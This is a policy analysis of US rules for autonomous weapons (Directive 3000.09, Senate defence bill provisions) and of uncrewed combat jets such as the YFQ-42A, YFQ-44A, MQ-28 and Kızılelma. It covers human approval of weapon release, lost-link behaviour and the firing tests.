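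A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule will be awkward to apply to machine-learning software, because a programme office in a hurry has an incentive to play down the effect of retraining.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
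- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. They may select only "materiel", meaning equipment, as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some jammers.

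The second exemption could cover an uncrewed jet that protects a crewed tanker, because the weapon doesn't have to be on the aircraft it defends. The exemption seems sensible if the jet shoots down incoming missiles while someone watches. A crewed enemy fighter is harder to classify, because it is equipment but destroying it will often kill the pilot. If officials accept the fighter as materiel and call the mission local defence, the uncrewed jet could select and attack crewed aircraft without either senior review.

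In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the two reviews at the request of one of the officials who would have carried them out. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but the reviewers outside the programme no longer check that they are met.

The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An earlier act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons.

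### Applying it to aircraft

| Aircraft | Class | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed C-130J, with or without Merlin's software | Outside the directive | Nothing |
| A330, KC-46 or MQ-25 used as a tanker | Outside the directive | Nothing, because a boom or hose isn't a weapon |
| Combat drone whose operator picks each target | Semi-autonomous | Human judgment, testing and legal review, but no senior review if it has no autonomous mode |
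| Combat drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | The same duties plus both senior reviews, unless it has one of the defensive roles |
| Combat drone that picks its own targets with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | The same duties plus both senior reviews, unless it only jams equipment |

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft will belong in one of the last three rows once they carry weapons. What a drone is programmed to do when it loses its link can decide which one. If an operator selects a target and jamming then cuts the link, the drone can finish the attack and remain semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If its software is allowed to switch to another target when the first one disappears, the drone is autonomous, even if it rarely does so. Officials classifying a drone should therefore read its lost-link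 instructions before they watch a demonstration in which the link works.

### Rapid Dragon, a transport that drops cruise missiles

Rapid Dragon is a US Air Force project that lets an ordinary cargo aircraft attack targets hundreds of kilometres away. The crew release a pallet of missiles from the rear ramp, much as they would drop supplies. Parachutes steady the pallet, the missiles fall out one after another, and each unfolds its wings, starts its engine and flies off. In December 2021, off Florida, an MC-130J, the special operations version of the Hercules, dropped a pallet carrying a live cruise missile, which destroyed its target.

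An aircraft with such a pallet in the hold is no longer an unarmed platform, so Directive 3000.09 applies to the aircraft and missiles together, even though the aircraft's wings, engines and flight software are unchanged. Once the crew deliver the pallet and go back to carrying food, the exclusion for unarmed platforms applies again.

If a person has assigned a target to each missile, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, however little the crew does. The definition allows software to control the timing of a shot, so on a C-130J with software such as Merlin's, the computer could fly to the release point and drop the pallet at a moment it had calculated. The person who picked the targets might be on another continent, and the pilot might know the targets only as coordinates. Bomber crews have long worked from coordinates too, so this isn't a new moral problem.

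The age of the decision matters as well. A bridge will still be in the same place when the missile arrives. If the pallet held anti-ship missiles instead, and one flew 400 km at 800 km/h, its target would have half an hour to move. A ship at 20 knots covers about 18.5 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of

$$\pi \times 18.5^2 \approx 1{,}075 \text{ km}^2$$

In a busy strait with one other vessel per 200 square kilometres, about five others would be inside the circle. Planners couldn't honestly claim that a person had selected whatever the missile hit unless they had sent it a newer position or had good reason to believe that its seeker could pick out the right ship.

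In its 2021 tests, the Air Force also sent new target data to the aircraft in flight. The classification stays the same if an officer chooses the new targets. If software chooses them and sends the coordinates automatically, no person has selected them, although the aircraft and missiles work as before.

### Two complaints about the definitions

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people who apply the directive look at the drone or the missile, while the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets increasingly makes the important choice. They point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. It now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to handle everything from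 detecting a target to attacking it. They would therefore extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

The proposal addresses a real danger, because a simple drone that attacks whatever coordinates it receives looks semi-autonomous if officials inspect only the drone. But the 2023 text may already cover the drone together with the software that selects its targets. It defines an operator as a person, so a target selected by software does not count as selected by an operator. It also leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's general dictionary, which has long included the equipment a weapon needs to work. If so, the proposal would mostly spell out what a careful reading already supports. That would still be useful, because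 a programme that wants to avoid two senior reviews has an incentive to read the text less carefully.

At one point CSIS goes much further and proposes to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That definition would include the MQ-25's surveillance software and perhaps a program that schedules tankers, and a handful of senior officials couldn't properly review everything it covered.

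Neither the old definition nor the new one covers software that proposes targets for a person to approve. If it proposes 50 an hour, the person has 72 seconds for each. The 2023 text explicitly allows such software in a semi-autonomous weapon, and under the CSIS wording the person's approval still counts as human intervention. Yet research on decision aids suggests that a person reviewing the software's proposals may be no more accurate than one working alone. Limiting approvals per hour might help more than any definition.

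An analysis in Just Security calls for a narrower change, mainly to the phrase "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The analysis also suggests that a category such as "any armored vehicle" might be too broad to count as a specific group. The directive already states that even a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a specific target group, so only the case of the scattered tanks is unresolved.

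Aircraft scatter faster than tanks. Suppose a drone's operator selects four fighters on a radar screen. At 250 metres per second, each could be 30 km away two minutes later and mixed in with other aircraft. If the drone has tracked all four without a break, it is still attacking aircraft that a person chose. If it lost them and later found four that look similar, it has chosen the targets itself. A revised directive could use unbroken tracking to decide whether a person chose the targets, because engineers can measure it and investigators can check it afterwards.

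The two analyses also differ on what a revision should do. Just Security hopes for terms that the public can follow, partly because the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner because, they say, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They weaken this claim earlier in the same paper, where they write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U.

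### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to CSIS, it required the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as far as public records show, the Pentagon had published no revision by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

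A newer version of the directive could exist without being public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but doesn't require the secretary to notify anyone else.

The direction of any revision is hard to predict. The memorandum calls for "controllability", the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. But a strategy memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January contains the line "speed wins", which Basumallik and colleagues take as a sign that the Pentagon will usually put speed ahead of caution.

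Annual reviews should help the policy keep up with the technology, but aircraft take years to develop. A drone could get its first approval under one definition of autonomy and come up for its second under another, so a revision should state which version applies to programmes already under way.

### The Senate committee's proposal

Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn much of the policy into law. On 10 June it finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) gives the vote as 18–9. The autonomy provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

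| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Some autonomous weapons may work with nobody watching | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off | Systems need a means to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
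| Incidents | Each service monitors its own weapons | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change | The existing review becomes law |

The draft covered in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon already uses this standard, which allows autonomous weapons, so the headline is misleading about robots. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft does firmly ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

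The duty to keep records seems the most valuable addition. After an attack on the wrong aircraft, investigators would want to know what the sensors detected and which candidates the software rejected, in as much detail as the boom records from the KC-46 accident near Newfoundland. A neural network's "logic" is harder to record, but its inputs and scores would still help a great deal. The repository would also help, because near misses are more common than disasters, so patterns show up sooner.

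Supervision is difficult because one of the main military reasons to build autonomous weapons is to keep fighting when jamming cuts communications, and a jammed drone can't be supervised in the ordinary sense. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee took substantial portions, would require that people be able to supervise or end the use of force. But the bill ties human responsibility to what is "appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that a drone designed to work without a link needs only a timer and a boundary. Congress would have to state any stricter requirement explicitly.

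The Coons–Reed bill might also give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. Its text (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the defence secretary to categorise each system by the human judgment needed to reduce risks to the department's personnel and to civilians. This requirement would cover AI capabilities as well as weapons, which would address part of the CSIS complaint about targeting software.

None of this was law by early December. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to move towards debating the bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), short of the 60 votes it needed. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). As far as public records show, no agreed text had appeared by early December.

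If the final bill omits the provisions, they may return in a later bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the draft, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A new Senate bill would still need the House's agreement and the president's signature.

### A command for autonomous warfare

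Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the same Senate draft would create a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star officer. On 30 September Hegseth announced his own plan for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

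Under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, officials are to send the president their choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach a first working capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee has expressed doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not grant that authority, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Funding is also uncertain because it was to come from a separate budget bill that might not pass, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

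The people planning the command want to base its purchases on results. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," they wrote in an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Under the 2023 directive, using a system in combat counts as fielding it, but entering it in competitions and exercises does not. A drone that picks its own targets therefore needs both senior approvals before its combat performance can be judged, unless it is exempt or has a waiver.

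The directive also does not provide for a command of this kind. Under it, the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, are responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commanders' duties mostly concern how they use weapons. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like" powers, including over acquisition, so a revised directive would have to give it the matching duties.

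## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to send into battle alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Their main job will be air-to-air combat, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). They will also extend the reach of the fighters' sensors. Unlike the X-62A, a CCA has no safety pilot aboard, so people can control it only through a data link or through orders they gave earlier.

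### Production before the first missile shot

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. The YFQ-44A followed on 31 October, 556 days after Anduril began developing it, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026).

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). An autopilot may use these values to work out how far to move the control surfaces, so a wrong value can make the aircraft respond too much or too little, and just after take-off it has little height in which to recover. The company's president said the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot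 Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The crash therefore provides little evidence about the software that chooses tactics, but it does show that a fault in ordinary flight software can still destroy one of these aircraft. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights in May, after about six weeks.

On 17 June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months ahead of schedule. The production versions drop the "Y", which marks a prototype, and become the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. The Air Force keeps the price secret. But Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter programmes, said it was meeting its goal of paying a third of the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The first contracts cover three batches, but Helfrich didn't disclose how the Air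 Force will divide them between the companies.

In June the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, Trevithick reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). At just under $30 million each, 500 would cost just under $15 billion, not including the mission software, which the Air Force buys separately. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for the first time for money to buy CCAs as well as develop them, according to *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026).

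The Air Force ordered each aircraft before it had fired a missile. In July, over the Mojave Desert, the YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). On 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120, this time from an internal bay, which helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small (Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). That target was also digital, so the tests covered the link, the order to fire and the release, but provided no evidence that the aircraft can find and hit a real opponent that is trying to escape.

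The U.S. Air Force's policy is to build the Collaborative Combat Aircraft while still testing it. A slide in its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reads "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected". The policy should get aircraft to squadrons sooner, but if a later test finds a fault in the airframe, the Air Force will have to repair aircraft it has already bought. Software is much easier to correct, which may be why the Air Force is willing to accept that risk.

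### Flight software, mission software and A-GRA

Each aircraft's maker supplies its flight autonomy software. Separate suppliers write the mission autonomy software, which handles tasks such as searching an area or getting into position to attack. In early tests, Collins Aerospace supplied the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns, sits between them. It consists of standard interfaces and reference code, and the consortium behind it also wrote a development kit for mission software companies, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft makers have to integrate the two kinds of software.

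In a simplified example, the mission software might calculate that the jet should be 10 km further north in 40 seconds and send that request in a standard format. The flight software calculates the bank angle and engine power, and sends back the jet's position and remaining fuel in another standard format. Another company's mission software can send the same kind of request without needing details of how the jet moves its control surfaces. DefenseScoop reported that in an early test, General Atomics connected Collins's program to the YFQ-42A's flight controls through A-GRA and switched on an "autonomy mode", in which an operator on the ground gave the commands.

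The Air Force wants this arrangement to avoid being locked into one supplier. In June it chose six companies that may sell it mission software over the next six years, and paid three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) to compete during the first six months. It plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

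That payment rule gives companies a good reason to listen to pilots. But pilots may prefer software that interrupts them with fewer requests for approval. The Air Force should also measure how often the software proposes the wrong target, and base the fee partly on that.

### What a swap means for testing

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents A-GRA as a way to deploy the best algorithms rapidly on any compliant aircraft. A standard interface makes new software easier to install, but it doesn't make that software behave like the software it replaces. Given the same order to intercept a jet, one program may approach head-on while another circles behind and passes over a town.

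New mission software counts as a new configuration for airworthiness purposes, so the responsible authority has to assess it. The work should be manageable if the flight software rejects any request that would overstress the jet or fly it into the ground, because engineers can then concentrate on that safeguard. The VENOM F-16s separate mission and flight software in a similar way. Engineers would still have to test how the two programs work together. For instance, when the mission software fires an AIM-120, which weighs about 160 kg, from under a wing, the flight software has to account immediately for the jet being lighter and out of balance.

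The flight software can't detect a bad choice of target. If a new program ranks targets differently or prompts for approval at a different point, testers have to repeat the trials that involve people and weapons. The retesting rules in Directive 3000.09 apply here too.

Six mission software suppliers and two aircraft make 12 pairings, or 36 combinations to check if pilots in F-22s, F-35s and the planned F-47 all direct them. A single supplier would reduce that to six. But both aircraft would then run the same mission software, so one bug could affect the whole fleet, whereas the autopilot fault in April grounded only the YFQ-42A.

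In its slides, the Air Force also promises "tailored airworthiness" and "risk tolerant flight test". Tolerating more risk is reasonable when an uncrewed jet flies over a desert, but harder to justify for software that will later help a pilot decide which aircraft to shoot down.

### One engagement, step by step

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot sent broad orders, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In the July missile test, Anduril's software received a target track (a running estimate of an aircraft's position and course), an operator ordered the jet to attack, and it fired.

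The engagement below is a hypothetical example that combines the two tests. The Air Force has not announced a live shot ordered from a fighter's cockpit.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Task order | Plans a route | The F-22 pilot orders a search and sets its boundaries |
| Search | Flies the pattern and points the sensors, or receives a track from another aircraft | Can change the order; needn't approve each turn |
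| Tracking | Combines sensor readings into a track and may suggest what the aircraft is | Should confirm that it is hostile, though the test announcements don't specify who does this |
| Positioning | Chooses the speed, height and angle of approach | Can call it off; needn't approve the manoeuvres |
| Order to attack | Waits | **Must approve the use of the weapon** |
| Release | Checks that the target is in range and fires | Nothing more, if the jet stays within the limits the operator set |
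| Missile flight | The missile steers towards the target and switches on its own radar near the end | May have little or no chance to stop it |

Suppose the enemy jet is 100 km away when the CCA detects it, and each flies towards the other at 250 metres per second. The distance between them shrinks by 500 metres every second. If the CCA has to fire at 50 km, the pilot has 100 seconds to identify the jet and approve the attack.

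If the pilot approves the shot after 40 seconds, the CCA still has a minute to fly before it fires. During that minute the target may turn for home, or a second aircraft may fly close to it. The approval should therefore apply to one track, expire after a short time and lapse if the CCA loses the track.

### What the Air Force has promised

The Air Force promised in its announcement of the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It added that only a human operator, who "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", may decide to release a weapon.

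In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests showed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a pilot picks a particular jet and the software then chooses when to fire. They are much harder to reconcile if the "parameters" are an area and a type of aircraft, and the software may shoot at anything that fits. A person makes a decision in both cases, but chooses the target only in the first. Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon is semi-autonomous in the first case, but in the second it is autonomous and would normally need senior review.

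The Air Force often calls CCAs "semi-autonomous", but that label doesn't determine how the Pentagon's directive classifies their weapons. Anduril used the word for the YFQ-44A's first flight to mean that nobody was flying it by remote control, while the directive's definition depends on who selects the targets. A jet can therefore be semi-autonomous in Anduril's sense and carry a weapon that isn't semi-autonomous under the directive.

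According to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026), the October flight was a milestone because F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct CCAs. But the Air Force's promise would also allow an operator at a ground station to give the order instead of the fighter pilot.

### When an enemy jams the link

Nobody can keep command and control of a jet "at all times" if an enemy cuts the link to it. The risk of jamming depends partly on distance, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the CCA is 20 km from the F-22 and 100 km from a jammer of equal power, the pilot's signal arrives 25 times stronger than the jammer's. If the CCA then flies ahead until it is 80 km from the F-22 and 40 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is four times stronger. Directional antennas and jam-resistant signals can make the link much harder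 to jam. But a CCA is most useful far in front of the fighters, where the link is weakest.

The Air Force's nearest answer to a lost link is shown in its slides, where several aircraft can give a CCA tactical orders, so another pilot might reach it when the first can't. This helps if the enemy has shot down the first fighter or if the second is better placed to reach the CCA, but it helps less if jamming drowns out every signal in the area.

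The jet needs a rule for what to do when it loses its link. Holding fire until the link returns would keep the Air Force's promise, but an enemy could then stop the jet from firing by jamming the link. Finishing an attack that a person recently approved also seems consistent with the promise, but attacking new targets doesn't.

The Air Force's promise that a human decides draws criticism from opposite directions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, has argued since 2012 that human supervision can be so limited that a weapon is effectively out of human control. Bondar and Mande of CSIS fear that the United States will fall behind if it doesn't experiment with more autonomy. Repeating the promise won't satisfy either side. The Air Force could answer both much better by publishing what a CCA is allowed to do in the first minute after it loses its communications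 link.

### Several aircraft for one pilot

In October, one F-22 pilot directed one CCA. The planned fleet of 1,000 implies more than one CCA per pilot, because Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, arrived at that number in 2023 by assuming two CCAs for each of 500 fighters.

Researchers who study how people supervise robots use a simple formula for the limit. Suppose each aircraft needs $I$ seconds of attention at a time and can then manage for $N$ seconds alone, and the pilot can spend a share $a$ of the time on them. The largest number the pilot can handle is

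$$n = a \times \frac{N + I}{I}$$

A pilot can probably direct fewer CCAs when each one needs more decisions. In an invented example, a CCA on a quiet patrol might need 10 seconds of the pilot's attention in every 60. A pilot who can spare a third of the time could then direct $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{60}{10} = 2$ of them. In combat, each CCA may need 10 seconds in every 20, so the same pilot could direct only $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{20}{10} = \frac{2}{3}$, which is less than one aircraft.

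Several CCAs can also request approval at once. If four do, and the pilot takes 15 seconds to check each request, the last aircraft waits a minute for an answer, by which time its target may be 30 km closer. A hurried pilot could approve all four requests in 10 seconds, and the engagement log would still record four human decisions.

The Air Force says pilots won't fly these aircraft. According to its slides, people will "battle manage" CCAs in teams by giving orders that state an intention and then monitoring the result. Maintenance staff will launch the jets, command centres will track them, and air traffic controllers or monitored software will handle them near the airfield, so a fighter pilot would take charge only during combat.

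Dividing the work like this should reduce the workload considerably, though each change of controller could cause confusion. If two pilots can give orders to the same CCA, both need to know who may release its weapons, and the aircraft should obey a stop order from either. The arrangement also doesn't prevent one pilot from receiving requests to fire from four aircraft at once. A limit on pending approvals would help with that.

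### Seconds to decide

The 100 seconds in the engagement above are fairly generous. If the CCA detects the enemy at 60 km and still has to fire at 50 km, the pilot has 20 seconds. In a dogfight, the pilot may have two or three. The CCA can manoeuvre without approval, but a person has to approve the shot, and that takes longer when the target is hard to identify.

"Pilot-defined parameters" can save time by letting the pilot decide earlier, at a calmer moment. The pilot can study the situation, select an enemy jet and authorise the CCA to fire once the jet is in range. But the earlier the pilot decides, the more can change before the CCA fires, so the software also has to detect changes that would make the pilot want to reconsider.

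Even a person with enough time may have nothing to check the software against. A CCA far ahead of the F-22 may be the only aircraft that can see the target, and if it labels the target hostile, the pilot must either trust the label or give up the shot. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. People were in charge of the battery, but its software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars.

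The Air Force's study of decision aids gives critics of human approval a strong case here. A useful approval screen would show the evidence and any contradictory readings, and make refusing as easy as accepting.

### Compared with a crewed fighter

The clearest advantage of a CCA is that it has no crew to be killed or captured, and no rescue team has to fly into danger to recover a pilot. It also costs a third as much as an F-35, so the Air Force could lose three CCAs for the price of one F-35. These advantages make CCAs a sensible choice for flying ahead of the fighters into air defences.

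Having no crew doesn't lower the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft. A fighter pilot can sometimes fly close and look, although pilots who fire at long range also rely on sensors. The more important difference may be how many aircraft in the area are really enemies. Suppose the software labels 95% of enemy aircraft as hostile and makes the same mistake with 2% of all others. If 10 enemies and 10 other aircraft are in the area, about 2% of the hostile labels are wrong. On a tense patrol before a war, with one enemy among 200 aircraft, about 81% are wrong:

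$$\frac{199 \times 0.02}{199 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.81$$

The same software can therefore be useful in wartime but dangerous in a crisis, when a mistake might start a war. A commander should probably require a second source of identification in peacetime, even if that means missing some chances to fire.

Losing an uncrewed aircraft may make a crisis easier to contain. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Holding back would have been much harder if a pilot had died. But an opponent may also be more willing to shoot at an uncrewed aircraft, and a government may be more willing to send one where it wouldn't risk a pilot. The Global Hawk was unarmed, whereas a CCA with an AIM-120 can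 kill the crew of another aircraft, and their government will not care much that the CCA was uncrewed.

### Profile

| | FQ-42A and FQ-44A |
|---|---|
| Control of flight | The maker's software flies the jet; people monitor it and can redirect it while the link works |
| Control of the mission task | A pilot or other operator gives broad orders; mission software works out the search, the approach and the firing position |
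| Control of any weapon | The Air Force promises that a human will decide on every release; software can carry out the firing sequence within limits a person sets, and how broad those limits may be is unclear |
| Worst credible failure | An attack on an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or one that starts or widens a war |
| Rules | Military airworthiness, airspace rules, permission to enter foreign territory, and missile-technology export controls if the range and payload are large enough; Directive 3000.09, a legal review of the weapon and international humanitarian law |

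## The MQ-28, the Kızılelma and national rules outside the United States

The American Collaborative Combat Aircraft have so far fired missiles only at digital targets, but two other uncrewed jets hit real ones in late 2025. On 29 November the Kızılelma, built by the Turkish company Baykar, destroyed a target drone over the Black Sea. Nine days later the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian division designed to fly alongside crewed aircraft, destroyed one in South Australia. Boeing and the Australian government have disclosed much more than Baykar and the Turkish government about how people controlled the shot and which rules apply.

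### The MQ-28 over Woomera

The MQ-28's target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made drone with a jet engine. Boeing (2025) described the engagement on 8 December roughly as follows:

1. The MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28.
3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified the target and tracked it. All three aircraft shared the data.
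4. The MQ-28 moved into a firing position.
5. The E-7A gave permission, and the MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 missile that destroyed the drone.

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed the hit and the E-7A's involvement, and the minister's announcement, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), also mentions the Super Hornet. Boeing provided the details of who tracked the target and who authorised the shot. Its account is consistent with the photographs in The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, which show no infrared search sensor in the MQ-28's nose, although the nose could have held a radar.

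Boeing called the MQ-28 test an "autonomous weapon engagement", while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. Under the definitions in US Directive 3000.09, the shot looks semi-autonomous, because people chose the target and the software worked out how to reach a firing position.

People gave only four commands during the engagement, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. That suggests a light workload, but the number of commands is a poor measure of autonomy because a single command can be anything from a steering correction to the whole decision to destroy an aircraft.

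The E-7A operator was well placed to judge the target without relying on the MQ-28's identification, because the E-7A has a powerful radar of its own and the Super Hornet's crew had identified the target separately. The weakness is that the MQ-28 needed one link for the target data and another for permission. If jamming independently blocked each link 10% of the time, both would be open only 81% of the time.

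The test was also easier than combat, since everyone knew the drone was the target. Neither Boeing nor the Australian government mentioned evasive manoeuvres or jamming when they announced the result.

### The Kızılelma off Sinop

Janes reports that the fifth Kızılelma prototype made the Turkish shot, near Sinop on the Black Sea coast. Baykar says in *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) that the aircraft's own Murad radar detected and tracked a fast, jet-powered target drone. The Kızılelma then fired a Gökdoğan, a radar-guided missile for targets beyond visual range, from under its wing.

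Five F-16 fighters flew in formation with the Kızılelma. The commander of the Turkish air force watched from one of them, and an Akıncı, another Baykar drone, filmed the test. Baykar does not describe the F-16s as helping to find the target.

The Turkish defence ministry also announced the hit, according to *El dron de combate turco Kızılelma alcanza un objetivo de prueba*, an article from Argentina's army engineering school, the Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército. The ministry has an interest in the jet's success, since Baykar built it for Turkish forces. It may also have a political interest, because one of Baykar's owners is President Erdoğan's son-in-law.

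The hit is more certain than which sensor found the target. The War Zone's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* noted that early reports left it unclear whether the jet had used its radar or its electro-optical sensor. Baykar later said it used the radar, but no outside observer has published data to confirm this.

Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025) reports that Baykar said the jet had employed the missile "independently". That could mean that the jet needed no other aircraft's sensors, or that nobody approved the shot. The first is far more likely. Baykar's head of flight training told a Turkish news agency that two pilots handle take-off and landing and one is enough during the mission, according to DonanımHaber's *İnsansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA, 2026 ilk çeyreğinde TSK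 envanterine girecek*. So someone on the ground was probably able to approve the shot, but Baykar hasn't said who did.

Baykar also claimed, wrongly, that no other uncrewed aircraft had ever shown it could fire at an aerial target. An American MQ-9 Reaper hit one with a shorter-range AIM-9 missile in 2017, as Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile* points out. The company's narrower claim, that the Kızılelma was the first uncrewed aircraft to use a missile of this range against a jet-powered target, seems correct.

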